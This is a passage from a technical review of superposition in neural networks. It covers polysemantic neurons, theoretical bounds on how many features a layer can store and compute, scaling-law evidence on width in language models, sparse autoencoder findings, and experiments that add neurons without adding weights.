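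Some neurons may also seem polysemantic only because they respond to a word that has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared pairs of sentences in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the same word used in two senses produced more similar neuron activity than two different words with the same sense. On inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word. But a conservative correction for this removed only about 6% to 10% of the neurons from the polysemantic group in GPT-2, a small language model, so shared words may account for only a minority of these neurons.

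### What would be evidence of a shortage

Counting the features that a layer holds would give stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues propose counting how many overlapping features a single readout can recover to a stated accuracy, then dividing by the layer's width. A result above 1 means that the layer holds more usable features than it has dimensions, which no rotation of separate features can achieve. The count depends on the readout. When two very sparse features are stored in opposite directions in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both, so the count is 2. A linear readout can recover only half of each feature's variance, so the count is zero if the required accuracy is higher than that.

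Defenders of the superposition hypothesis can use this distinction to answer the argument from chance. Collisions can explain why one neuron responds to both dogs and aeroplanes, but not how a layer with 1,000 dimensions could represent 10,000 recoverable features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar point about rotation. Its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, and has no concrete example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, but considers imperfect training one of the most likely alternative causes. Lecomte and colleagues present chance collisions as adding to the shortage account, not replacing it.

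Such a count is difficult in a language model because the features are unknown. Researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active directions. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so finding them doesn't show that there are more features than dimensions.

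Adding neurons could also help to separate the causes, since each predicts a different response.

| Cause of polysemantic neurons | Do feature directions overlap? | Can recoverable features outnumber dimensions? | Expected effect of adding neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of width | yes | yes | loss falls, and sharing ends once every feature has room |
| Chance collisions | yes | no | shared neurons decline in proportion to $1/m$, with little change in loss |
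| Rotation | no | no | no particular change |

The number of polysemantic neurons can fall as a network gets wider even if the narrower network had enough neurons, so a fall alone doesn't establish a shortage. With 256 features, going from 256 to 512 neurons should halve the number of chance collisions from 64 to 32, though both networks have at least one neuron per feature. The loss and the width at which features stop sharing neurons are better evidence, provided that each network has trained for long enough.

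Comparing separately trained models is another way to test the role of chance. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found counterintuitive interference patterns that two small language models shared. Interventions based on these patterns also changed the behaviour of larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Independent random starting weights would not systematically produce the same pairings, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shortage of room could explain the shared patterns, but so could correlated features. Prieto and colleagues showed that such features can also lead to overlap, and models that learn from similar texts would encounter similar correlations.

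Bereska and Gavves list superposition, rotation and redundancy from noise as competing explanations of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Until someone does, polysemantic neurons in a language model are only weak evidence that the model is short of width.

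## How much can a network of a given size store and compute?

The toy models show that training can make features share dimensions, but not how many features can share them. Mathematical results show that a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, but that the number of parameters a network needs grows at least in proportion to the number of new features it computes.

### The least possible overlap

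Suppose a layer stores $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $m$, and every direction $w_i$ has length 1. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the smallest possible average for the squared overlap between two different features:

$$\frac{n-m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

This formula follows from the table $A$ of all products $w_i \cdot w_j$, which was also used in the proof about linear readouts. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The squares of its entries add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. This total is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues equal $n/m$, which gives $n^2/m$. The diagonal contributes $n$, so the squares of the other $n(n-1)$ entries add up to at least $n^2/m - n$. Dividing by $n(n-1)$ gives the formula. Borobia and colleagues prove the same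 bound for the interference in any linear readout that registers each feature at its full strength.

With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the typical overlap (the root mean square) is at least 0.030. With a million features the minimum is 0.032, and adding more hardly raises it. The typical overlap therefore depends mostly on the number of dimensions, so the total interference on a given input depends mostly on how many features are present at once.

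Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum, so a low average overlap is not evidence that training found an efficient code. They also measured 40 released matrices of directions from language models, mostly from sparse autoencoders. All 40 were further from the minimum than random directions, at 0.6% to 20% above it. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the models had learned. One possible reason is that training makes related features overlap, as it did in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues.

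### Reading several features at once

If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width $m$. For random directions of a standard kind, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$, so about $e^{m\mu^2/4}$ directions can have pairwise overlaps below $\mu$. For $\mu = 0.1$, this gives about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 8,000.

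A later layer has to read features when several are present, and their false signals add up. Let $k$ now be the number of features present at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked what width allows one fixed linear readout to estimate every feature with an error below $\varepsilon$, for any $k$ features with any strengths between −1 and 1. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, the error from $k$ features is below $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, random directions have overlaps this small at a width of order $k^2 \log n$.

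Reading a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it can reduce interference. Suppose French has the direction $(1, 0)$ and formal style has $(0.6, 0.8)$, an overlap of 0.6. Reading along $(1, -0.75)$ gives French exactly, with no contribution from formality, and reading along $(0, 1.25)$ gives formality exactly. Garg and colleagues show that even features with almost parallel directions can be readable this way, so overlap between stored directions doesn't by itself determine interference.

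This freedom does not remove the factor of $k^2$, however. Garg and colleagues prove that any choice of storage and readout directions needs a width of at least order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}.$$

In a narrower layer, every moderately large group of features contains a pair in which one feature adds an error of more than $\varepsilon/k$ to the reading of the other. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature's reading has such errors from at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these errors have the same sign, so when an input contains just $k$ of the features that cause them, the errors add up to more than $\varepsilon$.

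Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout barely reduces the required width. A ReLU made a large difference in the toy models, but those models minimise an average loss. This guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features, in which all the false signals push a readout in the same direction and together can look like a real one.

On most inputs, false signals have mixed signs and partly cancel. The sum of $k$ random overlaps is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$, which grows much more slowly than $k$. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that with random directions, a width of order $k \log n$ is enough to read any given set of $k$ features with a small chance of failure. This is close to $E \log(n/E)$, the width at which Guo and colleagues' toy models began to represent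 every feature.

A more elaborate readout can work at such widths without failures. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Its best-known method finds the list of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations and has the smallest sum of absolute values. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this sparse optimisation recovers every combination of $k$ features exactly at a width of order $k \log(n/k)$.

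| Readout | Works for | Order of width | Width for $k = 50$, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every combination of $k$ features | $k^2 \log n$ | 34,500 |
| One linear map | a typical combination | $k \log n$ | 690 |
| Sparse optimisation | every combination | $k \log (n/k)$ | 500 |

The last column uses natural logarithms and sets all constants to one, which is too optimistic. The constants in the two proofs for linear maps raise 34,500 to about 645,000 and 690 to about 7,600 if errors must stay below 0.5 and the chance of failure below 1%. A layer with 645,000 dimensions for a million features would use only about 35% fewer dimensions than a layer with one per feature.

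A network may be unable to perform sparse optimisation, which solves a new problem for every input, because each layer does the same fixed calculation every time. Some methods break the optimisation into repeated small corrections, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out such steps. But the steps would use layers that could do other work. These methods also keep a running estimate of all $n$ strengths, and a layer with fewer than $n$ neurons cannot give each estimate its own neuron. Even if some weights could do all this, training might not find them.

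### What limited precision adds

The results so far treat activations as exact numbers. In a computer, each activation has limited precision. Shi and colleagues give the resulting bound: if activations lie between $-R$ and $R$, and two values must differ by at least $\delta$ to be distinguishable, then a layer of width $m$ has at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right)^m$$

distinguishable states. With 1,000 dimensions and 256 levels in each, that is 8,000 bits. Rearranging the feature directions changes which state stands for which combination of features, but it can't raise the number of states. Superposition therefore increases capacity in features without increasing capacity in bits.

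Sharing dimensions helps because a dimension dedicated to one sparse feature leaves most of its capacity unused. If a feature is present in one input in a hundred, its presence or absence carries only 0.08 bits of information on average, while a dimension with 256 levels can carry 8. There are about $2^{782}$ ways to choose 50 features out of a million, so about 782 bits can specify which 50 are present, and about 100 dimensions with 8 bits each could in principle hold them. For $k$ features out of $n$, the number of bits needed grows roughly in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$. At a fixed precision per dimension, any readout therefore needs a width of at least the same order as sparse optimisation does.

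### Computing new features

Networks must also compute new features from old ones. For example, a network might compute "French recipe" as the logical AND of "French" and "recipe". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how large a network must be to compute $F$ new features.

In their main family of tasks, the network has to compute an ordered list of $F$ ANDs, each combining two input features. In another family, the tasks are permutations, and the network has to output its input features in a different order. For each family, a single design must be able to perform every task, and only its parameters may change from task to task.

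The lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. The same $F$ ANDs can appear in $F!$ different orders, each a different task. Two tasks can't have the same parameters, because the network would then give the same outputs for both. The parameters must therefore be able to take at least $F!$ different settings, which requires about $F \log F$ bits. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least order $F \log F$ parameters. If it also has a fixed number of layers with $m^2$ weights each, its width $m$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{F \log F}$.

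This argument holds for any activation function and any wiring of the network. Adler and Shavit use a more careful proof to extend it to networks that give wrong outputs on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below half.

Logarithms to base 2 and constants of one give a rough idea of the sizes:

| New features $F$ | Neurons, $\sqrt{F \log F}$ | Features per neuron | Parameters, $F \log F$ | Parameters per feature |
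|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 365 | 27 | 130,000 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 220 | 20 million | 20 |
| 100,000,000 | 52,000 | 1,900 | 2.7 billion | 27 |

A hundred times as many features takes only about twelve times as many neurons, so superposition saves a great deal of width. But the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of features. Storage is far cheaper. If only a fixed few features are present at once, a layer can store a million of them in order $\log F$ dimensions, which is about 20 with constants of one. (How many bits a language model's parameters hold in practice is a question for measurement, which comes later.)

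A network with a dedicated neuron for every AND would need a million neurons, but each would have only two non-zero incoming weights, for a total of two million. That is fewer than the shared network's 20 million weights, but recording which inputs each neuron uses would also take at least $F \log F$ bits, by the same counting argument. Superposition therefore doesn't reduce the information needed to specify the task, but it does save memory on hardware that stores every weight, including the zeros. On such hardware, the dedicated layer would take up ten billion weights with 10,000 input features.

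### How close known constructions come

Adler and Shavit also describe networks that perform these tasks without error, using on the order of $\sqrt{F}\log F$ neurons and $F \log^2 F$ parameters. For a million features and constant factors of one, that is about 20,000 neurons and 400 million parameters, compared with lower bounds of about 4,500 and 20 million.

The construction assigns each AND a random set of neurons. Every neuron in the set receives both input features and has a bias of −1, so after the ReLU it outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, so other ANDs cause weak false signals. The network reduces these signals by averaging over each set, then uses a threshold to remove what is left. Input features that take part in many ANDs would cause too much interference, so the construction treats them separately.

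Training can apparently find similar solutions. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Shavit and a third author later identified the same routing pattern in small networks trained on lists of ANDs.

The bounds have limits. The main construction allows only two input features to be present at once. Extending it to $k$ features multiplies the width by a factor of order $k\,2^k \log n$, and for $k = 10$, $k\,2^k$ alone is more than 10,000. The lower bound relies on the order of the outputs, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that it may overstate the difficulty of tasks where order doesn't matter. For such tasks, they prove only that a network allowed to make errors needs order $F$ bits of parameters.

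The lower bound also concerns the ability to perform any task in a family, and a particular task may need far less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studied the task of computing the AND of every pair of $n$ features. In its construction, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair reads out their AND. According to Shi and colleagues, this takes order $\sqrt{n}$ neurons, ignoring logarithms, when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Adler and Shavit's formula would suggest a much larger width for the task's roughly $n^2/2$ outputs. The two results are consistent because the task here is fixed and the width doesn't include the weights needed to read out each pair.

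In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a stored vector must be if every pairwise AND has its own readout unit. When $k$ is tiny compared with $n$, the required width is $2k \log n$ if the designer chooses the best threshold and requires only that all outputs are almost certainly right. It rises to $16k \log n$ if the threshold is fixed halfway and the expected number of errors must approach zero, which is stricter because a rare unlucky case can produce many errors at once. In both cases, a million stored features would need about half a trillion readout units, so the narrow vector accounts for little of the network's total size.

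Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the all-pairs task with ample parameters, limiting only its width (the number of neurons). Newgas notes that such a network doesn't approach the parameter bound.

Adler and Shavit argue that their bound also limits how far one can shrink a trained model by pruning, quantization or similar methods. Shi and colleagues reply that this claim would require showing that the model's task meets the bound's assumptions. A language model performs one very large task, and nobody knows how much of it resembles an arbitrary list of ANDs.

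### The same budget with a different loss

The compressed-computation model is a network with 50 neurons that has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features. The features are sparse, and their strengths can be positive or negative. If each neuron handled one feature, the network could compute only 50 of the ReLUs. When Braun and colleagues trained it in 2025, it reached a lower loss than computing only 50 of them would give, which suggested that it was computing in superposition.

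Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found a different explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network had a bypass that carried its inputs around the neurons and slightly mixed them, so it was in effect trained to compute the ReLUs plus a small mixture of the inputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

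In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the bypass and changed the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) Each of the 100 features was present in one input in fifty, so an input contained two on average. When they trained the network on squared error, it computed half the features perfectly and did not compute the rest, which they call the naive solution. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it computed all the features about equally well, using 5 to 7 of its 50 neurons for each. Each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features.

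Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried the fourth power because it penalizes large errors more heavily. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so spreading small errors over all the features becomes much better than making large errors on half of them. The error also spread evenly with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

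Several tests support the claim that the network shares neurons among features. The naive solution has 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. They also built networks by hand, giving each feature five neurons chosen to keep overlaps small. These came within 12% of the trained network's loss, so the exact choice of neurons seems to matter little. With shared neurons, the network's outputs reach only about 81% of their correct strength, because weakening the outputs also weakens false signals.

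Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses across 400 small networks that varied in width, number of features and sparsity. With the fourth-power loss, average interference was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum. With squared error, it was about 19 to 32 times the minimum, even with the best linear readout.

Squared error doesn't always lead to the naive solution, since it produced sharing in the toy models of storage. One difference is that those models apply a ReLU to their outputs, which removes many false signals, whereas the outputs here are plain weighted sums of the neurons. Whether a network with too few neurons learns a shared code therefore also depends on the loss and the form of the output, even when features are sparse and the neurons are nonlinear. Language models train on neither of these losses, so we can't predict from their width alone which kind of code they will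 use.

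## Do real language models show signs of being short of width?

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether the features outnumber the model's dimensions. But they can measure how the loss changes with width. The toy models predict one pattern if a network drops surplus features and another if it lets features share dimensions. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that language models follow the second pattern. Their argument rests on experiments they published with a colleague in 2025.

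### Two ways for loss to fall with width

The 2025 experiments used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Each input contained one feature on average, and some features appeared more often than others. The three researchers used weight decay to control how many features the network kept.

In what they call weak superposition, the network keeps roughly the $m$ most frequent features and drops the rest. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is present, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1. For a very long list of features, the total is then proportional to

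$$\sum_{i>m} \frac{1}{i^\alpha} \approx \frac{1}{(\alpha-1)\,m^{\alpha-1}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%. In this case, the loss follows a power law only because the frequencies do.

In strong superposition, the network keeps nearly all features, and the loss comes from interference. To see how interference depends on width, take two random directions of length 1 and rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/m$:

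$$\text{average of } (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \frac{1}{m}.$$

A feature present at strength 1 therefore causes a squared false signal of $1/m$, on average, in the reading of every other feature. The biases and the ReLU remove part of this error, but the rest still falls roughly as $1/m$. Doubling the width halves it, and the feature frequencies hardly matter. This is an approximate argument, since the researchers did not solve the toy model exactly, but the trained networks agreed with it:

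| How frequency falls from common to rare features | Loss in weak superposition | Loss in strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| exponentially | not a power law | $1/m^{1.01 \pm 0.05}$ |
| as a power law with $\alpha = 1.2$ | a power law, but a slow one | $1/m^{1.0 \pm 0.1}$ |
| in a straight line | not a power law | $1/m^{0.89 \pm 0.05}$ |

The $1/m$ law did not hold when frequencies fell very steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5. The loss then fell faster than $1/m$ and again depended on the frequencies. The law also requires enough width to represent every feature. When one feature is present on average, the critical width that Guo and colleagues derived is only about 9 dimensions, up to a constant factor, so nearly all the networks here were above it.

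### A price on large weights

Weight decay normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. In these experiments, a setting of 0.1 produced weak superposition and a setting of −1 produced strong superposition. A negative setting pushes feature directions away from zero length, so training in the strong case rewarded larger weights instead of just not penalizing them. In a finer scan with 1,000 features, settings near 0.5 came closest to representing features without overlap. Higher settings suppressed even features that could have had their own dimension.

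The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows why penalizing weights has this effect. Suppose the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda|w_i|^2$ for each feature, which is similar to weight decay, though not identical to the version in these experiments. Storing a rare second feature opposite the first reduces the error by about $p/3$, but a direction of length 1 adds $\lambda$ to the loss. The network can reduce this penalty by shortening the direction. Once $\lambda$ reaches about $2p/3$, the best length is zero and the feature disappears. This threshold is 0.067 for a feature present in one input in ten and 0.0067 for one present in one in a hundred. Weight decay therefore first removes rare features, the ones that can share dimensions with the least error.

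A limit on width favours superposition, because a feature in superposition doesn't need its own dimension. The feature still needs weights, so a tight limit on weight size works against superposition.

The 2025 experiments used independent features. When features are related, weight decay can instead encourage overlap, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' experiments.

### Tests on language models

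A language model's output matrix has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the token's row by the final activations and adding up the products. The three researchers treated each token as a feature and its row as that feature's direction. By that count, the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 features but only 768 dimensions.

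The researchers examined four families of openly released models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. No token's row had nearly zero length, so these matrices represent every token and are in strong superposition by their definition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, though the data were noisy.

The researchers argue that a similar law should hold for the loss of language models, even though they don't train on squared error. Suppose the final activations point exactly along the correct token's row. The other tokens still get small scores because their rows overlap with it. These overlaps add two terms to the loss, one proportional to the overlaps and one proportional to their squares. In the first term, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the remainder depends mainly on which tokens can follow the same text.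 The second term falls with width as $1/m$.

The researchers then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0.$$

The fit used the same $C$ and $a$ for all models, but a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and text collection. $L_0$ is the loss that extra width can't remove, such as loss caused by the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, close to the 50% that a $1/m$ law predicts. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

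Weak superposition predicts a much slower fall in loss. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, so if a model with $m$ dimensions dropped the rarest of its $n$ tokens, the resulting loss would be proportional to $\log(n/m)$. With 50,000 tokens, going from 768 to 1,536 dimensions would reduce this loss by only about 17%.

### What the fit leaves open

Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers examined only the output matrix and treated tokens as features. That analysis supports an interpretation of the output matrix, but it doesn't show how the middle layers represent features such as "this text is in French".

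The output matrix is also a special case. A token whose row had zero length would get the same score in every context, so training strongly favors giving every token a direction. When there are more tokens than dimensions, some of these directions must overlap. A middle layer has no such list of required features. It could have no feature for an obscure village in Normandy, even though the output matrix has a row for every token in the village's name.

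Comparisons of overlap inside models of different sizes also need to correct for shared words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* traced extra overlap in neuron activity to shared words, and this extra overlap appeared at every layer of all nine models.

The match between exponents is weak evidence for a particular cause, because wider models usually have more layers too. In the four families, parameter count grew roughly as $m^{2.5}$, so an improvement due to extra layers could look like an effect of width.

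Redundancy could also produce a $1/m$ law. If many neurons estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to their number. The three researchers think this explanation is less relevant to language models because it assumes more capacity than the task needs, but the exponent alone doesn't rule it out.

### Separating width from depth

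Liu and Gore try to separate these effects by giving width, depth and training their own terms in one formula:

$$L - L_0 = \frac{A}{m} + \frac{B}{\ell} + \frac{K}{D^{1/3}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ is now the loss that more width, depth or data cannot remove. The researchers fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients $A$, $B$ and $K$. They attribute the width term to superposition. They attribute the depth term to averaging, because many layers seem to make similar small corrections whose errors partly cancel.

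For Pythia, Liu and Gore used training time in place of $D$. They estimated the width and depth terms by fitting three unknown numbers to only six models, and they describe this evidence as less conclusive than the evidence for the training term. The Chinchilla models cover more widths and depths and fit the formula well. But both fits assume the $1/m$ law, and a good fit doesn't show that superposition causes that law. Other theories derive scaling laws from power laws in the data, and Liu and Gore present their account as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

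If the formula is right, it shows how much of the loss is due to limited width. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. With a fixed parameter budget, making the layers 1% wider therefore means having about 2% fewer of them. This lowers the width term by 1% and raises the depth term by 2%. At the best shape, these changes cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term. A similar calculation for a fixed amount of training computation shows that the data term should equal the width and depth terms combined. The three shares of the loss that can still be reduced are then

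$$\text{data} : \text{width} : \text{depth} = 3 : 2 : 1.$$

In a model that divides its resources optimally, limited width would thus account for a third of the reducible loss. This fraction depends only on the exponents, not the coefficients, so it isn't an independent measurement of a shortage of width.

A slightly narrower model can make up for most of the lost width with more layers. Liu and Gore calculate that the best ratio of width to depth for Chinchilla is about 64. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. At a fixed parameter budget, these ratios correspond to widths from about two-thirds to 1.4 times the best width.

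Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off directly in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. They trained small language models in 152 shapes, at twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. The best depth grew approximately as the parameter budget to the power 0.46, which implies a power of roughly 0.27 for the best width. With ten times as many parameters, the best model would therefore have about 2.9 times as many layers and 1.9 times the width. Liu and Gore's formula predicts a factor of about 2.2 for both. The difference may be due to the models' small size, since the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. But in this range, adding layers was more useful than it would be if width were the main shortage.

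Sun and colleagues also used a measure that combines how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its input with how much the responses to different inputs overlap. From 10 million parameters upwards, shapes with a lower loss had a lower value on this measure, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. Harmful interference could produce the pattern in the larger models, but the measure doesn't separate overlap from strength of response and doesn't count features.

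### Features inside a production model

Sparse autoencoders give a more direct view of the middle layers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three of them on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million possible features. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

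Anthropic has not published Claude 3 Sonnet's width, so nobody outside the company can calculate the number of features per dimension. Large models with public designs from that period have widths in the thousands or low tens of thousands. The 12 million features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet far exceed those widths, so they almost certainly outnumber its dimensions by a large factor.

Capacity theory suggests that this many features could fit. If 300 out of 12 million features are present at once and the unknown constant is one, the critical width of Guo and colleagues is about 3,200 dimensions. With a hundred times as many features but still 300 present at once, it would be only about 4,600.

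But the researchers chose the size of each autoencoder, so 12 million is not a count of the model's own features. A larger autoencoder can divide the same information more finely. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The model itself might represent San Francisco with a single direction, eleven directions, or a continuous range of them.

The count can also be too low. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. An autoencoder was more likely to have a feature for a concept that appeared often in text. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion active features. The model may also represent a concept without a separate feature by combining others, such as "large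 non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. The researchers have no estimate of the true number of features, but they think they are quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all.

It's also uncertain how far the extracted features reflect the model. All three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Barez and colleagues caution that finding interpretable features doesn't prove superposition. Templeton and colleagues did show that many of their features affect the model's behaviour when amplified. This is good evidence that those directions matter, but it doesn't establish how many such directions the model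 has.

### Are larger models less short of room?

An early comparison of models of different sizes seems to suggest that real language models are short of width. The French neuron whose removal raised the loss on French text by 8% came from a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a French neuron from a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, the loss rose by only 0.2%.

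The effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold, so a single neuron may matter less in a larger model. The larger model may have several neurons for French, or separate ones for French nouns and French verbs. Either would make one neuron less important, even if the model still shared neurons among features.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect each of more than 100 features in seven models. On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons. Features for programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, but those for parts of speech and compound words changed little, and some simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. The researchers suggest that a larger model may have separate neurons for different kinds of capitalized text, such as abbreviations, constants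 in computer code and shouting. A feature that takes several neurons to detect is therefore not necessarily in superposition, because it may be a group of narrower features.

If larger models keep adding rarer and finer features, they may still be short of width. Liu and Gore's formula implies something similar about the loss. With the best allocation of resources, 64 times as much training computation doubles the width and halves the loss from limited width. But the losses from limited data and depth also halve, so limited width still accounts for a third of the reducible loss.

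The shortage may also differ between layers. In the toy models, large incoming weights and strongly negative biases help filter out interference. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the neuron layers, where models join tokens into words and phrases. Neurons for broader properties, such as a text's language, were most common in the middle layers, and many seemed to respond to only one feature. The same model could therefore be short of neurons in its early layers but have enough for broad features in its middle layers.

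The 2025 experiments suggest a clearer test of whether superposition causes the $1/m$ law. If it does, the width-limited loss should vanish once every feature has its own dimension. That would happen at a width equal to the vocabulary size if tokens are the features, or at a greater width if language contains more independent features than tokens. The models in the 2025 study are all several times narrower than their vocabularies, so their losses can't show where extra width would stop helping.

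## What happens when the budget is changed on purpose?

Comparisons of released language models can't separate the effect of width from those of depth and parameter count. Experimenters can instead change one limit and hold others fixed.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added neurons to small networks without adding non-zero weights. Their method, fixed-parameter expansion, starts from a trained network with one layer of neurons. It replaces each neuron with $\alpha$ copies, usually two or four, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among them. For example, a neuron with 32 incoming weights becomes two neurons with 16 each, and no input goes to both. The copies also need outgoing weights, so the researchers delete the smallest weights until the network has as many non-zero weights as it started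 with. They then train the split network and the original for the same length of time.

Kong and colleagues' main task has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and they treat each group as a feature. Each input is on or off, and the correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs of at least one group are on. A network with eight neurons reached an accuracy of 78.7%. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7%. An informed split, which keeps the four inputs of a group together, raised it to 99.4%.

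Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer collisions. A collision here means that one neuron receives all the inputs of two different groups, so training pulls its weights in conflicting directions. In the original network, every neuron has a collision for every pair of groups. Suppose each neuron instead receives a random $1/\alpha$ of the inputs. If a group has $k$ inputs, the neuron receives all $2k$ inputs of a given pair with a probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. There are $\alpha$ times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

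$$\alpha \cdot \alpha^{-2k} = \alpha^{-(2k-1)},$$

which is 1/128 for two copies and groups of four.

Random splits also do some damage, because they separate inputs that belong together. When a split sends 16 of the 32 inputs to each copy, the four inputs of a given group stay together about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, this leaves about 40% of groups without any neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which may explain why the random split did so much worse than the informed one.

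The original network had enough neurons for this task. Eight can solve it perfectly if each one detects a different group of four inputs. Such a neuron has equal positive weights from its group and a bias just negative enough that three active inputs can't activate it, so it responds only when all four are on. This solution uses only 32 of the original 256 incoming weights, but training didn't find it.

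Splitting also helped when neurons outnumbered groups. In a version of the task with an extra trainable layer before the neurons, a random split raised accuracy from 86.8% to 92.9% with eight neurons and four groups, and from 91.6% to 94.4% with 32 neurons and eight groups. A gain from extra neurons therefore does not prove that neurons were in short supply, because fewer inputs per neuron may make training easier.

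The image experiments include clearer shortages. Kong and colleagues used CLIP, an existing image model, to turn photographs into lists of numbers, and trained small networks to sort the lists into 100 categories. They also ran a control that gave each copy its own random selection of inputs, so two copies could receive the same input.

| Neurons before splitting | Accuracy of original (%) | Random split, no shared inputs (%) | Control, shared inputs allowed (%) |
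|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

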